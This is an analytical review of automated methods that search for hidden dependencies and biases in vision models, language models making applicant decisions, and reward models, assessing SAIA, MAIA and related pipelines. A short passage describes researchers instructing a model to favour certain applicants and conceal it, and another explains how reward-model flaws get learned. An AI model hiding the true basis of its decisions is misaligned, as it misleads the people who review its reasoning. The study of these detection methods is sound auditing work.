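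SAIA's prompt also narrows the search. It lists four categories of bias: settings and environments; demographic traits such as race, gender and age; technical factors such as lighting and camera angle; and spurious correlations in general. It then gives two sample answers, about a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches. The color white and beach settings are both among the planted attributes, though they are paired with other objects.

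Of the models in the lists, 93 depend on setting, gender or age, and 25 depend on colour, which the prompt illustrates with white dogs. Only the 13 models that depend on material or state involve an attribute that the prompt neither names nor illustrates. SAIA still has to work out which attribute matters for a given model, which can take many experiments, but in most cases it is choosing among types of attribute that appear in its prompt.

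### How a planted model computes its score

Each benchmark model combines two existing systems. Grounding DINO, an object detector, looks for the object. If it finds the object, a second system checks for the attribute. For most attributes, the second system is SigLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "a red bus". For age and gender, it is FairFace, which estimates both from faces.

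The score then follows a simple rule, where d is the object detector's score and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the dependency:

- no object: a random number between 0 and 0.1
- object with the attribute: d
- object without the attribute: (1 − α) · d

Suppose a bird detector relies on beaches, and Grounding DINO gives a clear picture of a gull a score of 0.80. If the gull is on a beach, the detector returns 0.80. If the gull is in a car park, it returns 0.40 (0.5 × 0.80) when α is 0.5, and 0.08 (0.1 × 0.80) when α is 0.9.

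The sources disagree about this formula. Li and colleagues describe α in the paper and on the project page as the factor that discounts the score, and the paper calls it a multiplication factor. But the paper also says that a higher α means a stronger dependency, which conflicts with that description. If the score were multiplied by α, the gull in the car park would get 0.72 at an α of 0.9, which is hardly a dependency.

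The paper's appendix describes an α of 1.0 as "no discount" but also reports that accuracy collapses as α rises above 0.5, so it doesn't establish which formula is correct. The formula with 1 − α, which comes from a conference poster by Li and colleagues, fits their description of 0.9 as the harsh setting and nearly everything else they report. The "no discount" label was therefore probably meant for an α of zero. The two formulas give the same result when α is 0.5.

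Under the poster's formula, a gull in a car park scores 0.08 at the 0.9 setting, which is within the range the model returns for images with no bird. By comparison, the dog classifier still got 73% of its test images right after the backgrounds changed. Results at 0.9 therefore show how well an agent detects an extreme dependency, and results at 0.5 are a better guide to how well it detects subtler ones.

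The known answer is also slightly inexact. If SigLIP misclassifies a sandpit as a beach, the bird detector makes the same error, but the official description is still "beach". Since SigLIP works from a phrase, it can only check attributes that somebody can put into words. MAIA's synthetic neurons had the same restriction.

Li and colleagues' poster shows one run of SAIA on a suit detector. SAIA looked at the highest-scoring pictures, tested black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. Its check on new images contradicted this, because some corporate pictures scored low and some of the others scored high. SAIA then tested the viewing angle, followed by men against women, and concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. In the next check, the three pictures shown from the group expected to score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72,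 while the three from the other group got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues use two measures to grade the agents' answers on the benchmark. The main one is the predictiveness score, the share of test images whose high or low response an explanation predicts correctly. For each explanation, they generate ten images that should produce a high response if the explanation is right and ten that should produce a low one. They run all 20 through the subject model, use a threshold to mark each response as high or low, and count the matches.

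Suppose the explanation for the suit detector is "relies on corporate settings". Seven of the ten images of suits in offices score high, mostly because the generator drew men. Six of the ten images of suits elsewhere score low. The explanation is right about 13 of the 20 images, so its predictiveness score is 0.65. The correct explanation, about men, might be right about 18 and score 0.90.

A useless explanation scores about 0.5 rather than zero. If 70% of all suit pictures score high for reasons unrelated to the explanation, it will be right about roughly seven of the ten images predicted to score high and three of the ten predicted to score low, or ten out of 20.

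Even the true description can score below 1, especially when the dependency is weak. At an α of 0.5, the detector score for a sharp picture of a woman in a suit might fall from 0.90 to 0.45, while a blurred picture of a man in a suit might keep its score of 0.40. No threshold classifies both correctly. Li and colleagues therefore also score the true descriptions and treat the result as the ceiling.

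The researchers compare SAIA with three other approaches. The MILAN-style approach describes the dependency from exemplars, without experiments. The MAIA-style agent runs experiments with the same tools and backbone as SAIA but does not test and revise its conclusion. The third approach, an ensemble, runs the MAIA-style agent ten separate times and keeps the explanation with the highest predictiveness score.

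SAIA outscored all three at both strengths. Its average score rose over successive rounds and approached the ceiling. Scores were higher at an α of 0.9 than at 0.5, and SAIA's took more rounds to level off at 0.5.

### SAIA revises its answer with nearly the same measure

These results somewhat overstate SAIA's performance, because SAIA revises its answer using nearly the same measure that grades it at the end. The check during a run and the final grade each use ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. The check compares the average scores of the two groups, whereas the final grade counts individual images in a new set. The only other possible difference is the image generator, since the paper names Flux for the checks and lists DALL-E 3 as the one used "for the evaluation".

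Some of the rise over the rounds is therefore built into the method, because SAIA keeps revising its description until it predicts this type of image, and the researchers then grade the description on how well it predicts the same type.

SAIA may try up to ten conclusions, so one could also do well by luck. An explanation that has nothing to do with the model, and has a 50% chance of being right on each image, has about a 2% chance of being right on 15 or more of the 20. With ten such explanations, the chance that at least one does this well is about 19%. Using new images for the final grade would catch most of these lucky cases, but not a description that predicts well for the wrong reason. For example, "corporate settings" will keep predicting fairly well as long as the generator keeps putting men in offices.

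The ensemble addresses part of this problem. It also gets ten attempts, and the researchers choose the best one by predictiveness score, so SAIA's lead can't come just from having more attempts. But SAIA also sees how the subject model scored each image generated from its conclusion, and the ensemble members don't. This feedback may help SAIA name the right attribute, or it may only help it write descriptions that do well on generated images, and the predictiveness score doesn't show which.

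The second measure can, at least in part. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true description of a planted dependency and two candidate descriptions, one from SAIA and one from another approach, and asked which candidate was closer in meaning to the true one. They repeated each comparison ten times. This check is more independent because SAIA has no access to the true description during its run.

SAIA's lead was smaller by this measure. At an α of 0.9, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's descriptions 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference was weaker at an α of 0.5.

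A 60% preference for SAIA's candidates doesn't show how often SAIA named the planted attribute. For example, SAIA's candidate might be closer for 60% of the models and further off for 40%. Or the candidates could be equally good for 80% of the models, so that GPT-4 effectively picks at random, while SAIA's is better for the other 20%. Li and colleagues report how often SAIA named the planted attributes only for a small set of models with two attributes.

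Even with the strong dependencies, GPT-4 preferred the MILAN-style description, which is based only on exemplars, in roughly four comparisons out of ten. This is probably because a strong planted rule is easy to see in the exemplars. If a bird detector gives scores near zero to birds away from beaches, its top 15 pictures will nearly all show beaches, provided the dataset has enough beach pictures. Experiments add less here than they would if the dependency were faint or if several features in the exemplars could explain it.

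### Dependencies that run against a stereotype

In 30 of the models, which Li and colleagues call counterfactual, the planted dependency reverses a common association. One detects aprons better when men wear them, and another detects glasses better on younger people. Each has a twin with the usual association. For example, the twin of the model that detects ties better on women detects them better on men. Because the twins share the same object and type of attribute, comparing them is a good test of whether an agent does worse when the answer is unexpected.

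SAIA's descriptions of the reversed models had lower predictiveness scores than its descriptions of the usual ones. The scores still improved over the rounds at both strengths, and Li and colleagues conclude that SAIA can discover surprising dependencies and doesn't merely repeat familiar biases. They think the scores were probably lower because the backbone's prior assumptions limit its hypotheses and bias it toward confirming those assumptions.

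Only the direction of the effect is unexpected in these models. The prompt mentions gender and age, and an experiment that compares men and women in ties works the same way whichever gender the detector is biased toward. Even this mild surprise was enough to lower the scores, which is a reason for caution about attributes the prompt doesn't mention.

The image generator is another possible cause. It almost always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. Li and colleagues tested how this affects SAIA's results on the tie detector that scores men higher. They replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in a set share of cases (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the gender dependency at all five settings, but it took more rounds when the pictures showed mostly men. If every picture shows a man, they can all get the full score, and nothing in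 the scores points to gender.

In that test, the generator's bias slowed SAIA down when it matched the subject model's bias. The two biases oppose each other with the reversed tie detector, so the generator is probably not the main reason for the lower scores, though a test on one detector can't rule that out. The photographs may also matter, since a dataset with few women in ties gives SAIA few exemplars to start from.

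In another test, the researchers replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with empty text, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of these trials and either ignored the bad pictures or changed its approach. When the generator doesn't follow a prompt, SAIA sometimes edits a real exemplar image instead.

Li and colleagues also measured how varied SAIA's hypotheses were by comparing their CLIP embeddings. The average similarity between hypotheses about the same model was 0.073, compared with 0.094 among the true descriptions of all the benchmark models. By this measure, SAIA's hypotheses about a single model were more varied than the planted dependencies across the whole benchmark. But varied hypotheses can still all be familiar. A list that included gender, lighting and beaches would score well for variety, even though the prompt mentions all three.

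### Two attributes at once

Trained models may rely on more than one attribute, so Li and colleagues built ten more models from five pairs of attributes: red buses in a city, ties on men in an office, wooden benches on a beach, vases with flowers in a home, and aprons on women in a kitchen. For each pair, one model gives its full score only if both attributes are present (AND), and the other does so if at least one is (OR). The table shows how many attributes each agent identified.

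| Models | Agent | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five AND models | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Five AND models | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Five OR models | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Five OR models | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the AND models and 20% of the OR models. With only five models of each type, each model accounts for 20 percentage points, so the exact rates mean little. The gap between SAIA and the MAIA-style agent on the AND models is still large, and SAIA's check explains it well. After concluding that a bench detector relies on wood, the MAIA-style agent stops, while SAIA generates pictures of wooden benches in different places. It finds that the benches away from beaches score low, so it has to look for what else the detector relies on.

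Li and colleagues suggest that the OR models are harder because the agent stops once it has found one attribute. This may explain the one OR model for which SAIA found a single attribute, but in three of the five it found neither. A better explanation for those three, given in the appendix, is that SAIA had trouble isolating the planted attributes and sometimes named others that tend to appear with them. For the detector that accepts either wooden benches or benches on beaches, it reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. This names neither attribute but is close, since such benches are often made of wood and a beach is a natural setting.

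Changing one attribute of the bench image at a time reveals the dependency in the AND model but not in the OR model. Suppose the dependency is strong and a wooden bench on a beach scores 0.80. In the AND model, changing the wood to metal or moving the bench to a park lowers the score to 0.08. In the OR model, the score stays at 0.80 after either edit and falls only if both are made together. An agent that starts from the best exemplar and tests one hypothesis at a time might therefore discard two correct hypotheses.

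Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs may well have overlapping cues of this kind, because sand, sea and open sky tend to appear together. If either sand or sea alone could raise the corgi score, an agent that replaced only the sand would wrongly conclude that the beach made no difference.

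## Are the dependencies reported in real vision models new?

Researchers already know about the dependencies they plant in a model, so a failure that nobody anticipated has to come from an unaltered one. Both vision agents have examined such models. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on ResNet-152, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. In 2025, Li and colleagues ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, an object detector that they describe as trained for autonomous driving.

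### MAIA on an ImageNet classifier

For each class, MAIA received the class name and a function that returned the classifier's probability for that class. It had to find either settings where the probability dropped even though the object was still in the picture, or a subset of the class that the classifier preferred. *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that built MAIA, reports that MAIA found the classifier was likely to mislabel black labradors, which suggested a bias towards yellow ones. MAIA found no preference for flagpoles.

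A low probability for "labrador" is not always a fault. The classifier's probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes add up to one, so a higher probability for another class can lower the one for "labrador". One of the other classes is the flat-coated retriever, a similar dog that is usually black. The classifier may have seen too few black labradors in training, or black labradors may be hard to tell apart from flat-coated retrievers.

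Many apparent errors on ImageNet are answers that people would accept. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, had people check the predictions of ResNet-101, a smaller relative of ResNet-152. When they counted a prediction as correct if at least four of five people agreed with it, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%. An agent that searches for low probabilities will pick up cases like these along with real faults.

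MAIA's instructions for this task suggest looking for biases related to gender, ethnicity, context and breed. They don't mention coat colour, so the labrador result is new in the weakest sense, though "breed" is a close hint. Colour was already on published lists, so the result is not a new kind of failure. It could be a new instance, but neither the paper nor the news article claims this.

Rott Shaham and colleagues call the whole experiment exploratory, write that it "surfaces only broad failure categories", and don't measure how many of the reported preferences are correct. The flagpole result is mildly reassuring, since MAIA had been told to reveal biases and did not produce one for every class. But the researchers warn that a lack of evidence from MAIA is not evidence that a bias is absent, so the classifier may still be biased on flagpoles.

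### SAIA on CLIP and YOLOv8

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image into a vector u and a phrase into a vector v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Li and colleagues studied "scientist" by scoring images against the phrase "A picture of a scientist". For YOLOv8, they used the object's detection score.

SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle. Li and colleagues checked these claims on generated images and then on real photographs selected for having or lacking the relevant attribute. The table shows the average scores.

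| Finding | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: teacher, classroom | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP: scientist, traditional laboratory | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8: pedestrian, crosswalk | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| YOLOv8: biker, rear or 45-degree view | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the real photographs show the same dependencies and strongly support the findings. The gap has the same direction in every row, but its size differs a lot. For teachers, it shrank from 0.05 on generated images to 0.02 on real ones. For wine glasses, a third CLIP concept, it shrank from 0.06 to 0.01. CLIP's scores usually fall in a narrow range, so small gaps can matter, but these two are weak support without a measure of how much the scores vary between photographs.

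The pedestrian result is the most striking. People who use a detector normally ignore anything that scores below a set cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.25, a pedestrian who scored 0.49 would count and one who scored 0.07 would not. However, photographs taken at crosswalks may differ from other street photographs in other ways. For example, the people in them may be closer to the camera or less often hidden behind parked cars. The comparison shows that crosswalks predict the score on real photographs, but not that they cause the difference.

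Whether all four dependencies are failures is also debatable. A classroom is one of the few visible signs that a person teaches, so a model could hardly recognise teachers in photographs without using the surroundings. The same is partly true of scientists, although a preference for *traditional* laboratories could make a model less likely to recognise geologists in the field and scientists who work at computers. The YOLOv8 findings are easier to call failures, because a person crossing a road without markings is still a pedestrian and a biker seen from the front is still a biker.

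### Comparison with earlier studies

Li and colleagues write that the CLIP and YOLOv8 findings have "not been previously documented" and, elsewhere in the paper, that they were "never observed before". These specific instances may well be new. There may be no earlier report that YOLOv8 detects bikers better from behind, for example. But the paper doesn't describe the search of earlier work on these two models that would be needed to check.

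Being undocumented is also an easy standard to meet. A model that recognises 1,000 objects, each of which might appear in 100 settings, has 100,000 possible dependencies on setting alone. Researchers will never write up more than a small fraction of them, so almost any dependency that an agent reports will be undocumented for that model.

The claim is wrong if it means that these are new kinds of failure, because the paper's list of known dependencies already includes pose, background scenery and co-occurring objects. The paper also cites earlier studies of the role of backgrounds in object recognition (Xiao and colleagues, 2021), networks that fail when familiar objects appear in strange poses (Alcorn and colleagues, 2019), and hidden context bias in object detectors (Dreyer and colleagues, 2023). Li and colleagues name the Xiao and Dreyer studies among the inspirations for their benchmark.

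Classrooms and laboratories are backgrounds. A crosswalk is either part of the background or a co-occurring object, and either way it fits an existing definition of contextual bias. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes this bias as occurring when elements other than the target object appear more often in one class than in others, so a classifier can use them to identify the class. The biker finding concerns the angle between the object and the camera, and studies of pose vary that angle.

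Methods without an agent had also named dependencies of these kinds in words. *Say My Name* (2024) describes a method that attaches keywords to the images of a class, and applies it to ImageNet photographs, including a set collected because classifiers tend to get them wrong. For stick insects and rhinoceros beetles, the keywords included "hand", "thumb", "plants" and "foliage", because several photographs showed someone holding the insect among vegetation. The researchers treat this as a possible bias and did not confirm it by experiment. An agent could test it by editing the hand out of the picture, but the researchers noticed the possible bias without using an agent.

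### What SAIA's instructions supply

SAIA's instructions include four categories of bias and two sample answers, and these may have shaped its findings on real models as well as on the benchmark. The next table lists the findings in unaltered models alongside the closest wording in each agent's instructions.

| Finding | Closest wording in the instructions | Known kind |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152: black labradors (MAIA) | Breed | Colour |
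| CLIP: classrooms, laboratories (SAIA) | Settings and environments; the surfboard example | Background |
| YOLOv8: crosswalks (SAIA) | Settings and environments | Background or co-occurring object |
| YOLOv8: rear and 45-degree views (SAIA) | Angle | Pose |

Like the classroom finding, the surfboard example pairs an object with the place where people usually photograph it. The word "angle" appears in the instructions. If naming the type of attribute counts as naming the answer, none of SAIA's four findings is new, even in the weakest sense. But SAIA still had to work out which setting or angle mattered for each object, and the instructions don't mention classrooms, laboratories or crosswalks.

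When a conclusion fails its check, SAIA receives a second set of instructions for forming new hypotheses, which repeats the same list of categories. The documentation of its tools contains further suggestions, in sample programs that change a landscape to autumn, spring or winter, and a photograph to night, daytime or snow.

Backbone models can follow such examples too closely. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two weaker models as MAIA's backbone, LLaVA-Next and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Both often copied the sample code instead of designing experiments, and generated pictures of "a dog standing on the grass" because that phrase appeared in the documentation. GPT-4V did better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a later model, so SAIA probably didn't copy in this crude way. It is harder to rule out that the examples subtly influence which hypotheses SAIA tries first.

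The instructions also mention race, lighting, angle, scale and image quality, but none of the listed benchmark models depends on these. So nobody has measured SAIA's accuracy on the type of dependency in the biker finding.

SAIA looks only at pictures that contain the object, which narrows the search further. A driving team would also want to know whether YOLOv8 reports a pedestrian on an empty crosswalk, but SAIA's task doesn't include checking for this.

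SAIA's "spurious" category is broad enough to cover almost anything, so the instructions allow unusual answers. A person auditing a model would also start with a list like this one.

### Two replies

One reply is that novelty matters less than usefulness. For a company that plans to use YOLOv8 on country roads, knowing that this detector may miss people where there are no crosswalks is much more useful than knowing that object detectors in general rely on context, because the company can then collect photographs of such roads and test the detector on them. Li and colleagues describe SAIA's purpose as surfacing dependencies and leaving practitioners to judge which ones are harmful for their use.

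This is a good argument for running such agents, even if every finding belongs to a known kind, but it does not show that they find what auditors would have missed. An experienced auditor asked which surroundings to test for teachers, scientists and pedestrians would probably suggest classrooms, laboratories and crosswalks early on. The biker finding is less obvious. An auditor might well have tested the viewing angle, but would not necessarily have predicted that rear views score higher. One possible cause is that cars often approach bikers from behind, so driving footage may contain many rear views.

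The other reply is that SAIA can depart from common associations, since it made progress on the benchmark's counterfactual models. This only partly answers the objection, because those models reverse a familiar effect and don't require SAIA to propose a type of attribute its instructions don't mention.

The findings about teachers, scientists and pedestrians all follow common associations. This could be because SAIA tends to look for such associations, or because CLIP and YOLOv8 really do rely on them, having learned from photographs in which teachers usually stand in classrooms. The published examples don't show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues present five concepts across the two models and don't report how many others SAIA examined, or how often it found an unexpected dependency or none at all.

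### What a run without the categories would show

A direct test would be to run SAIA twice on the same benchmark, once with its usual instructions and once without the four categories and the two sample answers. Li and colleagues don't report doing this. A full ten-round run costs them about $3, so two runs on each of 130 models would cost at most about $780.

Suppose SAIA, given its usual instructions, identifies the planted attribute in 83 of the 118 models whose type of attribute the instructions mention or illustrate, and in 6 of the 13 that depend on state or material, which the instructions don't list. Suppose also that without the list of categories, it succeeds on 59 of the 118 and 6 of the 13. The list would then account for 24 successes, all on attributes of the types it contains. If the results instead stayed at 83 and 6, the list would have made no difference. Thirteen models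 are too few for a precise comparison, so a good version of the test would include more models with unlisted attributes, such as the direction of shadows.

A third run could use a misleading list containing only technical biases. If SAIA then attributed a gender dependency to lighting, the instructions would be influencing its conclusions as well as its first guesses.

Li and colleagues break down SAIA's scores on its own checks by type of attribute, and the scores rose over the rounds for state as well as for gender, age, colour and setting. The instructions don't list state, such as whether an umbrella is open or a kite is flying, so SAIA was not confined to the types they do list. The evidence is limited, because only seven models depend on state and a rising score doesn't show that SAIA named the right attribute. An open umbrella is also easy to notice in the exemplars, so SAIA may have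 found the attribute there rather than thinking of it unaided.

Success without the list would not be conclusive either, because the backbone may have learned the same categories from its training data. But the test would be informative on unaltered models. If SAIA examined CLIP without being given any categories and still reported only backgrounds, colours and people's traits, the instructions could not be the reason. If it reported an attribute that fits no published list, and the effect replicated on new photographs, that would be a new kind of failure.

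Neither agent has produced such a result in the work described here. The evidence is also limited and dated, consisting of a preliminary demonstration with GPT-4V and a few examples with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2025 comparison that gave MAIA a GPT-4o backbone, doesn't add to this evidence because it had MAIA describe single units rather than look for failures of a whole model.

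## What has automated search found in language models that people had not listed?

The vision agents examined only three unaltered models. Researchers have searched language models more widely, though without an agent free to choose its own steps. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin and colleagues examined seven models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the Qwen team's QwQ-32B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model made yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loan applications and university applicants.

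The search is a fixed pipeline. Language models carry out most of the steps, but the researchers set the order, and no model uses earlier results to decide what to test next.

The pipeline looks only for what Arcuschin and colleagues call unverbalized biases, in which an attribute changes a model's decision but does not appear among its stated reasons. Each model tested writes out its reasoning before it decides, and people may read that reasoning to check why an applicant was turned down.

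### From 30 applications to a list of biases

The hiring task has 1,336 inputs, each a résumé with a job description. The loan task has 2,500 inputs and the admissions task has 1,500. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a standard clustering method uses the vectors to sort each task's texts into ten groups of similar texts. The pipeline takes three texts from each group, which gives 30 varied examples per task.

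OpenAI's o3 reads these examples and proposes concepts that might influence a decision. For each one, it writes an edit that strengthens the concept, an edit that weakens it, and an instruction for checking whether a piece of reasoning mentions it. It proposed 260 concepts for hiring, 256 for loans and 131 for admissions.

GPT-4.1-mini then uses the edits to write counterfactual pairs. GPT-5.2 inspects the pairs and rejects concepts whose edits change too much besides the concept itself. Removing these and any duplicates leaves 90 concepts for hiring, 152 for loans and 79 for admissions.

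GPT-5-mini then reads the subject model's reasoning on the unedited inputs, and the pipeline drops any concept that the subject model uses to justify its decision in more than 30% of them. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. The pipeline later applies the same 30% limit to the pairs in which the decision changed.

Testing starts with 200 inputs and the number doubles at each stage, while weak concepts drop out. By the end, the surviving concepts have been tested on 766 to 2,500 inputs.

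### The statistics in one loan case

Arcuschin and colleagues gave 2,500 pairs of loan applications to Claude Sonnet 4. The finances in each pair were identical, but one sentence gave the applicant a minority religion in one version and a majority religion in the other. The model approved the minority version 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 decisions.

More than 92 decisions changed, because some changed in the other direction. The reported effect and probability are consistent with Claude approving only the minority version of about 222 applications and only the majority version of about 130, and making the same decision on both versions of the other 2,148. The 130 don't show that Claude sometimes disfavours minorities, because the researchers ran the subject models with some randomness, so the same application can get a different answer on another run.

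As in the corgi example, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed, here 352, and measures how far their split is from even:

z = (222 − 130) / √(222 + 130) ≈ 4.9

A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in a million times. (The paper's table marks this test as one that stopped early, which is hard to square with 2,500 pairs. If it stopped at 1,490, as another of Claude's loan tests did, the net difference would be about 55 decisions.)

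The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of concepts tested, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. For Claude's loan decisions, 84 concepts passed the first check on the reasoning, so the threshold for each was about 0.0006. The p-value for religion is far below that threshold.

Testing in stages gives a concept more chances to pass by luck, so the pipeline requires much stronger evidence early on. With a final threshold of 0.0006, a concept tested on half of the applications would need a probability of about one in a million to be accepted then. The pipeline also drops concepts that have less than a 1% chance of reaching the threshold. These two rules reduce computation by about a third.

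All 52 effects in the paper passed the stricter test, but only 35 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The intervals are probably wider than they need to be, because the Agresti–Caffo method used to compute them was made for two unrelated groups of applicants and doesn't account for the pairing.

### Familiar and unfamiliar biases

The next table counts the effects in the published results. Each effect is one concept that passed every filter for one subject model.

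| Attribute | Hiring | Loans | Admissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11 | 7 | 4 | 22 |
| Race or ethnicity | 11 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| Religion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| English proficiency | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spanish ability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 23 | 17 | 11 | 51 |

(The paper's text has 52. Its breakdown by model suggests that the missing one is a second gender effect, for Gemma 3 12B on loans.)

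Gender, race and religion make up 45 of the 51. The only exception in hiring is Spanish ability, for one model, and admissions has none. Every gender effect favours women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favours the minority. An earlier study by Karvonen and Marks found gender and race biases with the same résumés.

The raw count somewhat overstates the familiar share, because o3 often proposed the same idea in different words. Gender appears six times in the hiring table alone. Counting each attribute once per model and task leaves 31 results. Of these, 25 concern gender, race or religion, and the other six, about a fifth, are less familiar findings about language.

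The filters also affect that fifth, so it doesn't fairly measure how well o3 generates ideas. In one hiring test, adding a statement about willingness to learn raised the interview rate by 18 percentage points, and living near the job raised it by 20. Neither is in the table, because the models' responses openly gave these as reasons. The same filter removed many race and gender concepts. One of the race concepts in hiring counts as a finding only for QwQ-32B, because the other six models cited it in their responses. The results therefore depend heavily on what a model tends to mention. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, against 6% for GPT-4.1, and it has only three effects in the tables.

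The check on the edits may be more likely to keep race and gender than other concepts, because changing a name or a pronoun leaves the rest of a résumé intact, while it's hard to make a candidate more senior without rewriting much of their work history. In hiring, the check removed 65% of the concepts it examined.

Some concepts missing from the published tables had effects similar in size to those listed. To test robustness, Arcuschin and colleagues reran nine hiring concepts on Gemma 3 12B with three new sets of edits and no filters. Willingness to relocate, which is not in the tables, raised the interview rate by 2.2 to 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 to 2.6 points for Spanish ability, which is listed. Employers may have good reason to care about relocation, but the comparison suggests that the tables are a selection from a longer list of small effects.

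### The three language findings

Loan applications in fluent English did better than the same applications with grammatical errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points, in both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Formal writing helped by 3.3 and 4.4 points in the two Gemma models. These effects look real, because when Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search on Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds, they found both in four of the five runs, but found a preference for minority ethnicity in only two.

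It is less certain that formal writing is the cause. In the published example, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal applicant wants one so that the family can recharge and make lasting memories. A human or AI loan officer might react to the mention of family as much as to the tone.

Spanish ability raised QwQ-32B's interview rate by 4 percentage points for a technical job that didn't require it. To see whether other languages had the same effect, the researchers tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised the rate by 3.5 to 5 points in all four. French and German had very little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. These are rough estimates that would not pass the full pipeline's threshold. Still, Arcuschin and colleagues read them as a sign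 that ethnic or cultural associations play a part, which would make the most unusual hiring finding partly a form of a familiar bias.

The effects also varied by task. Formal writing had no significant effect in hiring, and Spanish had no significant effect in loans or admissions. English proficiency had a 21.5-point effect in hiring, but 79% of the relevant responses mentioned it. An auditor who assumed that the loan findings applied to another task would have been misled about both the size of the effect and whether it was hidden.

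Arcuschin and colleagues call the language biases previously unknown, but this means little for the loan task. They made the loan dataset themselves, so nobody had analysed it by hand for any bias, including gender. The language biases are new in the weakest sense, that o3's instructions don't name them, and they may well not have been reported in these models before. It's hard to see them as new kinds of bias, since a bank's auditor could easily have put poor grammar and casual tone on a checklist, and fluency in English is an obvious proxy for where someone comes from.

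### A list written without the answers

To propose concepts, o3 is given only the applications, not the subject model's decisions, and it is not prompted again after the tests. Its list is much longer than the one an analyst would write for TCAV, but both lists are complete before the first test.

This limits the surprises that the pipeline can produce. A test may have an unexpected result, such as the direction of the religion effect, but the idea for the test can't come from anything the subject model did. Suppose a model approved more loans when the application gave the income before the debts. If o3 didn't suggest the order of the facts as a possible bias after reading 30 applications, the pipeline would never test it, however strong the effect. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline tests only the biases that the proposing model suggests.

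The instructions narrow the list further by having o3 list what a "malicious or biased human" might pick up from an application, with special attention to factors that should not matter, such as protected attributes. This is a sensible way to find discrimination but a poor way to find faults that only a language model would have, because the search is based on human prejudices.

Withholding the answers from o3 guards against circular tests. Showing them might not have helped much anyway, because an effect of 3.7 percentage points is about one extra approval in 30 applications, which nobody could spot by reading the answers.

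The researchers also planted biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants and to hide it. The pipeline caught 34 of 40. However, it had already proposed these concepts in an earlier run, so the test shows how well it confirms an idea but not how often it would come up with the right one.

### Reward models, where the search can see the scores

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers use these scores to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. If the reward model gives high scores to something it shouldn't, the language model may learn to produce it.

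People had listed many reward model biases, starting with length, well before anyone automated the search. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured known biases in five reward models. On maths questions, an older model preferred long answers, while several newer ones overcorrected and marked down correct answers for being wordy. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Sycophancy, or flattery of the user's opinions, also persisted. Work on removing biases still tends to start from a list of known ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features of style, including length and the number of paragraphs, and *BiasReducer* (2026) gives length, confidence and sycophancy as examples of its predefined attributes.

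*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) placed no such restriction on the search. Unlike o3, its proposing model reads sample answers together with the reward for each. It suggests attributes that might explain the rewards and refines the promising ones over several rounds. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove an attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model favours it while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answers without it.

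The search examined Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics. Ten of them were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for triple spaces, which Wang and colleagues traced to a single typo. A proposing model given only the users' questions would have had no basis for suggesting it.

This is the best candidate so far for a failure that nobody anticipated. Formatting was already a known weakness of reward models, so on a broad definition the spacing is only a new instance of it. But the usual lists cover formatting that serves some purpose for the reader, such as headings, bullet points and paragraphs, so an auditor working from them would probably not have tried inserting three spaces in a row.

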